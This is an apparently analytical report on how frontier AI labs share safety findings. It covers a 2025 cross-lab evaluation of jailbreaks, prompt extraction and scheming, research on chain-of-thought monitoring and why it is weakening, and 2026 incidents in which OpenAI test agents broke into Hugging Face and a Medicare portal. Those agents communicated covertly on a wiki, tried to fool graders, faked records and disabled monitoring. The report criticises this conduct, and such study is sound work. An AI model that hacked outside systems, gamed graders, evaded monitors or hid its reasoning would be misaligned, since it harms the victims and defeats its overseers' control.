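The Forum's members keep their warnings to each other private, but in the summer of 2025 two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and they published the results on August 27. These results are the clearest public evidence of what labs can learn from each other, although it is hard to tell how much of what was found either company already knew.

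### The 2025 joint evaluation

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with its own GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Some of these are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. OpenAI's testers used the Claude models through a public API, the connection that outside developers use, so they could study the models' behavior but not their internal workings. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves rather than the products that customers used.

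OpenAI first checked whether a model puts the instructions of the business that deploys it above those of the user. For example, testers placed a password in the model's hidden instructions and tried to talk the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. The Claude models also did slightly better than o3 in longer conversations where the user pushed the model to break its rules. But OpenAI's testers had developed those conversations against OpenAI's models and then replayed them, so the test may have missed some of Claude's weaknesses.

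To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI asked 60 forbidden questions, disguising each in about 20 ways. The reasoning models resisted most of these attempts. The Claude models were most vulnerable when the disguise turned a harmful request into a question about history. OpenAI's o3 usually resisted that disguise but sometimes failed when the request was in code.

In tests of factual accuracy without web browsing, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. On questions about real people, o3 refused far less often and gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it also made up more facts.

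OpenAI also looked for scheming, such as lying or deliberately doing badly on a test. It had worked with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, to build 13 simulated jobs in which a model could gain from misbehaving. In one, the model got an impossible programming task and could either admit failure or claim success. OpenAI ran each job 100 times. Overall, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, and there was almost no difference between the two companies' models.

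According to heise's *Jailbreak or drug lab?*, Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were "more permissive than we would expect" and that o3 refused too many requests. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic still considered o3 better aligned than its own Claude Opus 4. Companies don't often publish comparisons that favor a competitor, so Anthropic probably wasn't treating the exercise as advertising.

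### What the labs hadn't known

OpenAI mostly responded that Anthropic had confirmed what it already thought. It wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found "generally align with our own active research priorities", and that GPT-5, launched earlier that August, was less prone to flattery, made-up facts and misuse. A company does most of the work on a model well before launch, so the exercise probably had little to do with those improvements. OpenAI's list of lessons includes no flaw that it first heard about from Anthropic and then fixed.

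Anthropic drew the more general lesson that no single team can explore every useful idea for a test. It later released Petri, which Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes as an open-source tool that uses AI agents to create test environments for other models. Petri may have spread Anthropic's methods further than the joint exercise did, because any developer can use it without an invitation.

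Still, OpenAI found a fault in its own tests. It had used an automatic grader to decide whether each jailbreak succeeded, and the grader scored Claude below o3 and o4-mini. When staff read the answers, they concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors. In one case, the user was a landlord who wanted a professional-sounding way to turn away people with babies or disabilities. Opus 4 replied with lawful criteria for choosing tenants and a summary of fair housing law, and the grader counted this as a successful jailbreak. The grader made such errors with every model, but more often with Claude, so testing a rival's models made the fault easier to see.

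OpenAI also noticed that when o3 planned to lie, it typically wrote this in its reasoning, while Opus 4 often avoided words associated with lying, even when it deceived. A safeguard that searches a model's reasoning for signs of deceit would therefore have worked better on o3 than on Opus 4. A lab that studied only its own models could easily have missed this difference.

Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* noted that Anthropic had barred OpenAI from its tools earlier the same month because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken the terms of service by using Claude while building new GPT models. The results still came out, but a commercial dispute could end an exchange like this at any time.

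Newer models have long since replaced the ones in the exercise, so its scores are almost no guide to the safety of current products. In June 2026, Amazon also found a flaw in another lab's model, a jailbreak in Claude Fable 5, but the discovery led to a government order rather than a joint report. The closest thing to a successor to the exercise is a pilot that Apollo announced with OpenAI in November 2026. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside a developer and test specific claims, such as whether its monitors cover all its internal uses of AI agents. Apollo doesn't sell a competing model, so OpenAI has less reason to limit what Apollo sees. But the pilot is also voluntary, and it doesn't share one lab's knowledge with another.

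### Research across company lines

Labs also develop methods together. The best-known example is *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025). The paper has 41 authors, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon (every member of the Frontier Model Forum except Microsoft) and from governments, universities and non-profits.

A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers or acts. On a hard enough task the model needs to write its reasoning down, much as a person needs paper for long division. A monitor, usually another AI model, can therefore read it and raise an alarm if the first model seems to be planning something harmful. Korbak and colleagues considered this kind of monitoring promising but imperfect, and thought developers could easily lose it. They recommended that developers consider how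 their design decisions affect it. One such decision is whether to use *latent reasoning*, in which a model does more of its thinking in internal numbers and less in words, leaving less for a monitor to read.

The paper gave the labs a shared description of the method and its risks, and other researchers soon built on both. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed a simple way to track whether people can follow a model's reasoning and whether the reasoning covers what led to the answer. By November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) called monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. OpenAI might have adopted this position without the joint paper, but a lab that quietly gives up a safeguard has more to justify when researchers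 from five competitors have publicly agreed that it is worth keeping.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), a more recent collaboration published on December 3, examines how models acquire unwanted behaviors. It has four authors from Apollo and one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI models that people can't trust. The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. It introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common.

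The framework predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work on every type of task, such as working out what the grader wants instead of what the user asked for. *Physics of RL*, an earlier forum post, suggested the same with a toy model. Suppose a training run contains 100 types of task in equal numbers. A trick that works on only one type can earn reward in at most 1% of attempts, while a habit of pleasing the grader can earn it in all of them. With only two types, the trick could earn reward in up to half of attempts, so the general habit would have a much smaller advantage. In the toy model, grader-pleasing can win even if it starts out very rare, as long as training is varied enough.

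This paper is too recent to have changed what labs do. It offers a way to measure the problem, which could help labs compare results from different training runs, but it isn't a safeguard they can install. According to the paper, its research agenda and broader judgments belong to the Apollo authors alone. Anthropic and OpenAI each let an employee contribute, which is valuable, but neither company promised to use the results.

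### The ceiling on sharing

Sharing can only spread methods that somebody already has. If the best monitor at any lab catches 60% of a certain kind of misbehaviour, perfect sharing brings every lab up to 60%, and the other 40% still goes undetected.

Reasoning monitors show how this ceiling can fall. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, published its latest evidence on December 2, 2026. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier model to monitor another as typical practice and reports that several properties that make this possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

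One of these properties is a model's need to write down its working, which gives a monitor something to read. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing any working, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model AISI had previously tested could do this only with problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

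Recent models are also better at leaving something out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, and in a simulated test they more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Because researchers explicitly told the models to omit things, the tests don't show how often a model would do so in ordinary use. Models still have difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

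OpenAI had reached a similar conclusion three weeks earlier. It found that better initial training on text and some design changes improve a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI called these measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

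This is a problem for labs that want to base a safety case on chain-of-thought monitoring. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argued that such a case would need evidence that a model can't cause a catastrophe without writing down its reasoning. That gets harder to show as models become able to solve longer problems without written reasoning. Jordan Taylor, who led AISI's research, wrote in a personal comment that oversight at present is "Not great, not terrible", but also thinks researchers may be on "easy-mode" compared with what is coming.

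### When labs fail together

A shared method can also make labs fail at the same time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI agents at five labs attempt the same kind of misbehaviour. If each lab has built its own monitor, each monitor misses 20% of cases, independently of the others. If the labs all adopt the best available monitor, it misses only 10% of cases, but the same ones at every lab.

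| | Five different monitors | One shared monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of labs that miss a case | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one lab misses it | 67% | 10% |
| Chance that every lab misses it | 0.03% | 10% |

The shared monitor halves the average number of failures and makes it much less likely that somebody looking for a weak lab will find one. But it also makes it about 300 times as likely that nobody notices the misbehaviour. This undermines the exchange of warnings, because a lab can warn the others only about things it has caught. When labs use different monitors, one that catches a problem can alert those that missed it. A single shared monitor leaves one case in ten unnoticed everywhere, and even a well-run forum would have no warning to pass on about those cases.

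Different labs' safeguards aren't really independent, and the joint evaluation gives a little evidence on this. OpenAI told the models to act as maths tutors who must not reveal the answer, then tried to persuade them to reveal it. Some prompts worked on at least five of the seven models, and so on models from both companies. However, the two best performers, o3 and Sonnet 4, tended to fail on different prompts. Appeals to authority or kindness worked better on o3, while claims that the rules had changed worked better on Sonnet 4. The two labs had many weaknesses in common, but each could also have caught some of the other's failures.

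Monitors that all read the same kind of evidence are likely to overlap more than that. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which reasoning monitors fail: the written reasoning omits the relevant information, includes it in a form nobody can understand, or states it clearly but the monitor still gets it wrong. Labs can protect themselves against a monitor's mistakes by building different monitors, but this doesn't help when the information is missing. If 8% of misbehaviour leaves no trace in the written reasoning, every monitor that relies on the reasoning misses that 8%. In the example, the chance that all five different monitors miss a case would then rise from 0.03% to about 8%, nearly as high as with the shared monitor.

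Diversity would therefore require different kinds of evidence, such as a model's actions or internal activity, as well as its reasoning. It might also require monitors built from other labs' models. According to monika_j and Hobbhahn, developers often build monitors from their own internal models, so a monitor may share blind spots with the agent it watches. A lab could use a rival's model as a second monitor, but few labs would agree to send records of their internal work to a competitor.

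### More eyes on one method

The best reply to this worry is that a shared method gets more scrutiny. If six labs each kept a secret monitor, outside researchers couldn't test any of them, and some might be much worse than their owners believed. By contrast, within seventeen months of the joint paper on reasoning monitoring, researchers had proposed ways to measure the method's decline, listed what a safety case would need, identified the kinds of training that weaken it, and tested it on unreleased models. The public knows about the ceiling largely because the labs and AISI studied the same method and published the results.

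Outsiders can also check findings that labs publish. In July 2026, Apollo and OpenAI reported an experiment in which they gave a model invented documents about what its grader and somebody else, such as its users, wanted. Versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in training were more inclined to side with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) describes an attempt at the same experiment, made during a training course, on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This doesn't refute the finding about o3, which went through a different training run, but it is a good reason not to assume that every lab's models respond in the same way. An outsider could not have run this check if Apollo and OpenAI had shared the experiment only privately.

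But scrutiny takes people and computing power. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that the pace of development and rising computing costs were putting pressure on the researchers who evaluate frontier models. Many monitoring techniques are also so new that their limits are poorly understood, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026). Finding a weakness in a method doesn't produce a replacement, either. For example, AISI says other methods can't yet fully replace readable reasoning.

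*Monitorability Is Trainable* shows that a lab can train a model to write reasoning that is more useful to a monitor, even when earlier training has made that reasoning less useful. Researchers still need to find out whether the gains survive further training and deliberate attempts to evade the monitor.

Even if they do, a lab might have to turn down a faster or cheaper design to keep its model's reasoning readable. The joint paper recommended only that developers "consider" the effects of such decisions, and more research won't make a company choose the slower model.

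The ceiling also wasn't the problem in the most serious public case so far, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report as saying that the reasoning monitor the company now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

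## What came to light after AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Three weeks earlier, another OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Agents are models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks with little supervision. Nobody had told these agents to attack anyone. Any lab that tests agents could have a similar accident, so labs have good reason to warn each other. Both cases also left a detailed record of who found out what, and from whom.

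### Who knew, and when

Most of the dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's August 26 technical report. Those for Medicare come mainly from almost 100 pages of Australian government emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges into a timeline.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents got in | July 11–13 | June 19 |
| Victim learned of the break-in | By July 16, from its own security team | September 11, from an email OpenAI had sent the day before |
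| OpenAI knew its agents had done it | July 20 | By August 12 |
| Victim learned that OpenAI was responsible | July 20, from OpenAI | September 11, from the same email |
| Public learned of the break-in | July 16, from Hugging Face | September 24, from the Australian government |
| Public learned that OpenAI was responsible | July 21, from OpenAI | September 24, from the Australian government |
| Other labs learned | No record of a warning before the public announcements | No record of a warning before the public announcement |

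Hugging Face announced the intrusion before OpenAI knew it was involved. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later, OpenAI received an alert about strange activity in its research systems, and on July 20 its staff found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. The two companies connected the cases within a day of sharing their findings.

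Voluntary exchange worked well here, although it was between a lab and its victim, not between rival labs. OpenAI also told the public only a day later. But Hugging Face already had the server name, so OpenAI's role would probably have come out anyway.

OpenAI's announcement (2026) didn't mention that the company had seen signs of trouble for weeks. Around May 26, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were doing much the same, and the staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop it. On July 5, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software store. It took the store offline and told the software's maker about the flaw the next day. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and by July 8 agents had reached the internet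 again.

According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the agents' message board at the time, or didn't see why it mattered. So the information didn't get from one team to another within a single company, even though antitrust law and competition weren't obstacles there. OpenAI had 46 days, from May 26 to the start of the attack, to connect the signs.

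The earlier signs became public in stages. In late July, Hugging Face published a detailed account, while OpenAI offered only a short update (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI first described its agents' earlier activity on August 5, at the Black Hat security conference, and gave the full dated account three weeks later. OpenAI conceded that some of the signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

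The Medicare case went much more slowly. Somebody had asked the agent to research medical spending, and it got into the portal and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found this while reviewing billions of past agent runs and had logged it by August 12. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, four weeks later. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information.

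The email came 83 days after the break-in. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure, according to Hollingworth (2026) in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*. The government caused some of the delay after the email. Albanese's office didn't hear about the break-in for another nine days, and officials worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready.

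The main difference between the cases is that Hugging Face caught the intruder and Services Australia apparently didn't. When the victim notices nothing, everyone depends on the lab to check its own records and disclose what it finds.

### Investigators by invitation

OpenAI invited outsiders to study the Hugging Face attack during its own investigation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company asked them back twice, and they spent six days there in all. They worked from about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

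METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to want to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI's first announcement had said they were after the solutions to a hacking test. This matters to other labs because locking up the solutions more carefully wouldn't stop agents from going after the grader.

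There was so much material that METR had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators caught the model making mistakes and couldn't rule out that it had misled them on purpose. Some of the attacking agents had also faked small parts of their own records.

OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions in advance, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report says so. In a footnote, METR admits that its staff worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Krueger of the University of Montreal,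 who said that access for groups like METR is "entirely at OpenAI's discretion".

METR's findings about the agents are probably the most reliable published so far. But the agreed questions didn't cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. Those questions matter most for judging voluntary disclosure. Within two weeks, people OpenAI hadn't invited began to provide answers.

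### What reporters found

In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI agents had been using a little-used German programming wiki as a message board, where they swapped tips on cheating in tests. Independent researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective counted more than 15,000 edits by agents over about two months. Unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. According to Nolan, OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the story appeared. The company denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

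OpenAI also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing incidents of this kind. That appears to be true, and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement has no separate category for them either. But OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face attack without a standard and could have done the same here. Representative Pat Ryan said that after that attack he and a colleague asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and that it refused to answer.

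A second Reuters story, carried by Claims Journal as *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), reported that agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and looked for flaws in the site as early as May. OpenAI had already disclosed part of this in its August report, which said that agents had used exposed Hugging Face logins in May and that OpenAI had no evidence linking this to the July attack.

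*Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of September 26, gave the largest number of incidents. Its unnamed sources said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The total probably makes the problem look worse than it is, because it includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and some tests in which the companies were trying to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents weren't known to have harmed anyone.

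Anthropic's published figures show how such totals can arise. Its model Opus 5.5 tried to escape from its test environment in 1.5% of runs in which it couldn't complete the task any other way. At that rate, 500,000 such runs would produce 7,500 attempts. But the Axios sources said that some of the incidents happened in the real world and that many weren't yet public. OpenAI told Axios that it had paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards, and Altman said the company's review had been slower than he would have liked.

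Three days later, The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) described emails that two employees had sent to top executives months before the Hugging Face attack. The employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures in response. OpenAI replied that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

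If the employees' account is right, someone at the lab had identified the weakness early enough to act on it. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, wrote the same day that the headline would be "Exhibit One" if anyone sued over the agents' attacks (Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*).

### What officials could demand

California sued OpenAI on November 16. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had opened an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI for evidence on September 30. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable".

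The complaint's most important allegation about disclosure is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is right, about two thirds of the known incidents were missing from the public record. The count can't be compared directly with the tens of thousands in the Axios report, which included many failed attempts and much less serious behaviour.

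OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out one company over a challenge every major lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying when agents depart from instructions (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

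The state wants a court order to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $400,000, so the order and the loss of profits are the larger threat. Boone also reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure that internal agents had been able to disable monitoring. A lawyer at another lab might conclude that publishing less is safer.

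Officials using other powers brought out smaller facts. The public knows that OpenAI had logged the Medicare break-in by August 12 because an Australian senator asked for the documents and a minister tabled them in parliament. By then the Australian government was planning an AI safety law for 2027. The European Commission confirmed only after press coverage that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the German wiki, and it wouldn't say when the report had arrived. Under a legal duty to report, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, a regulator can therefore learn of an incident while the public and other labs hear nothing.

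### Did the labs warn each other?

The public record doesn't show that any lab privately warned another about any of these incidents. OpenAI told the software maker, Hugging Face and Services Australia, and said it was notifying the owners of other services that its agents had used. The five actions it listed on July 21 don't include briefing other labs. On July 24, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were publicly demanding more details about the attack, and OpenAI answered that it would publish its lessons "for everyone" after finishing its review. Those executives, at least, apparently hadn't received the details privately.

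The labs may still have exchanged information privately. Warnings through the Frontier Model Forum are confidential, so a briefing among its members in late July could have left no public trace. The flaws in the software store may not have needed a special warning, because its maker could repair them for every customer. But no manufacturer can fix the broader problem that agents can find each other through a service they share, and other labs could not read about it in detail until August.

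A warning from a rival probably would not have prevented the attack either. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in a report published in May, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks, according to The Decoder. The general danger was public knowledge, and OpenAI also had more specific warnings from its own alarms and, if the New York Times report is right, from its employees.

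There is little evidence that other labs changed their practices because of the attack. OpenAI shut down the models involved, tightened its test environments and added monitoring. Anthropic commissioned an outside organisation to examine its models' behaviour, but Axios doesn't say whether the Hugging Face attack was the reason. The September White House accord, which includes a promise to keep models from hacking other systems, came ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement and followed a month of damaging news stories. According to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed incidents in which their systems escaped from tests and attacked outside infrastructure, so at least four labs had relevant information to share with the others.

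METR has urged companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. The outside review is more important than the logging, because OpenAI logged the Medicare break-in and Services Australia still did not hear about it for another four weeks.

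## Whether shared practices are adopted and kept

OpenAI's own alarms went off weeks before its agents attacked Hugging Face, but the company didn't connect the signs in time. A lab can also fail to understand a rival's warning in time, or act on it and then undo the fix a year later.

Outsiders can't see how labs respond to private warnings, but they can check whether labs keep their public promises. This is only indirect evidence of how labs respond to warnings, but it is probably the best available.

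### Sixteen companies, thirty indicators

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked how far companies had carried out the 2023 White House commitments. Sixteen companies had signed, with eight joining the original seven in September 2023 and Apple following in July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report flaws. A company got a point only if it had itself published evidence by December 31, 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, 480 scores each. They disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, largely because the commitments were so vague, and the whole team then resolved the disagreements.

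OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%) and Apple last with four (13%), though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was a little over half. These results are now nearly two years old, but they are still useful because they separate joining an exchange from using it:

| What a company had to show | Companies that showed it |
|---|---|
| It belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
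| It shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Its forum shares information about risks | 7 of 16 |
| It shares non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 |

All 16 companies passed the first test because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Wang and colleagues gave no further credit for this because it wasn't clear that anyone in the consortium shared information about risks. So every company kept the one definite promise in the sharing clause, joining a group, but fewer than half could point to a forum that passed on information about risks.

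The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against about 41% for the other ten companies. Probably the companies that already did the most about safety were also the ones that founded or joined the Forum. The members also include most of the largest developers, which have the most staff to write safety documents. Membership itself earned points too, because the indicator for a forum that shares information about risks went mostly to the Forum's members. That could explain about 3 points of the 33-point gap. The Forum may also have contributed by publishing technical reports, which are partly meant to help companies keep such commitments.

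The scores can be too low or too high. A lab that quietly fixed every flaw its rivals reported would get no credit for it. 14 companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, many of them only because they didn't make models that produce either. OpenAI got the top score, but one of the five points it missed was for giving its trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection got that point.

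The largest gap is that nobody knows what the companies would have done without the commitments. A company that had tested its models since 2022 got the same point as one that started because of its commitment. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, stating what they did and whether the commitment changed their behaviour. A similar report on the Forum's warnings would help a lot.

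### The grades of 2026

The most recent broad scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic came first with only 2.66, on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI got 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, the Chinese lab DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

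The grades by subject are more interesting here than the totals:

| | Information sharing | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | B− | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | B− | C | D |

Existential safety means preparation for AI that people might lose control of. Each of the three companies got its best grade in information sharing, one of the six subjects. This is consistent with labs finding it easier to share information than to change what they do, but the reviewers may also have set a lower bar for openness.

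Letter grades like these depend heavily on who gives them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Four of the nine companies didn't answer the institute's survey.

The index also ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, mainly because it ran a wide range of tests and worked with outside testers. Sixteen days after the institute stopped collecting evidence, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal. OpenAI's staff had already seen warning signs by then, but no reviewer could have known that. A scorecard built from public documents is fairly good at finding companies that have no safety policy but much worse at finding those that don't follow theirs.

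### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are the best example of one lab's practice spreading to others. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and hoped that competitors would write something similar. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months. Anthropic has a reason to exaggerate its influence, but the dates are consistent with its claim. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) confirms that all three companies had detailed policies before the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where governments asked the rest of the industry to follow.

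Sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish its own framework. By December 2025, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, up from three before the Seoul summit. Of the 20 signatories, IBM and Samsung had published documents of a different kind, and METR listed six that hadn't published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute.

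The first three frameworks all dealt with models that could help people build biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. METR later compared the published frameworks and found the same main parts across them: tests for severe risks, protection against theft, limits on how people can use a model, and some way of holding the company to account.

It isn't clear how much of this came from labs learning from each other. The first two followers probably copied Anthropic to some extent, since no law required a framework at the time. Most later frameworks appeared after governments asked for them in Seoul. By 2026, labs also had legal reasons to publish. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices meet California and European Union requirements.

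Labs adopted mostly the form of a framework. Each company still chooses its own thresholds, so two labs could test the same model, both follow their frameworks, and reach opposite decisions about releasing it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that even the fuller frameworks published in 2026 sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards, which could narrow these differences if other labs accept it.

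Anthropic reports that some companies, which it doesn't name, have gone beyond adopting documents and installed classifiers similar to its own to guard against biological weapons. These were relatively easy to adopt, because a classifier works alongside a finished model and, in Anthropic's experience, the safeguards at this level came at a reasonable cost. A rule that might stop a model's release would likely be harder to adopt.

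### What the labs took back

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the strictest part of its scaling policy. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old version matched levels of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and included a commitment to pause. Semafor described it as a binary trigger under which the company would stop training a model that reached a threshold unless it could be certain of safety.

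The new version lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and separately what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two lists differ most for the most dangerous capabilities. For example, if a model could help a well-funded team develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied to more kinds of use. Its much stricter advice for the industry is that a developer should make a strong argument that even such a team couldn't misuse or steal the model, which would probably require security that could resist very capable attackers.

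An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead." The July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls this a "collective action problem" because if one developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace. This is the same problem as in the earlier game of two labs promising to delay. Anthropic adds that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before it had to pause while competitors continued.

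Ten months earlier, OpenAI had written in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the update singled out this clause.

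The conditions make the clause better than an unconditional right to follow the worst competitor. But OpenAI decides whether each condition is met, and the third is easier to meet than it looks. The worked example at the end of this section shows why.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. The labs may have copied each other, or they may have responded separately to the same pressure. Either way, labs that share norms publicly can copy each other's escape clauses as easily as each other's safeguards.

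### A promise to adopt

Anthropic's new policy does contain something that the old one lacked, namely written promises about how it will respond to other labs' safety measures. They cover three situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has a highly capable model and no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone.
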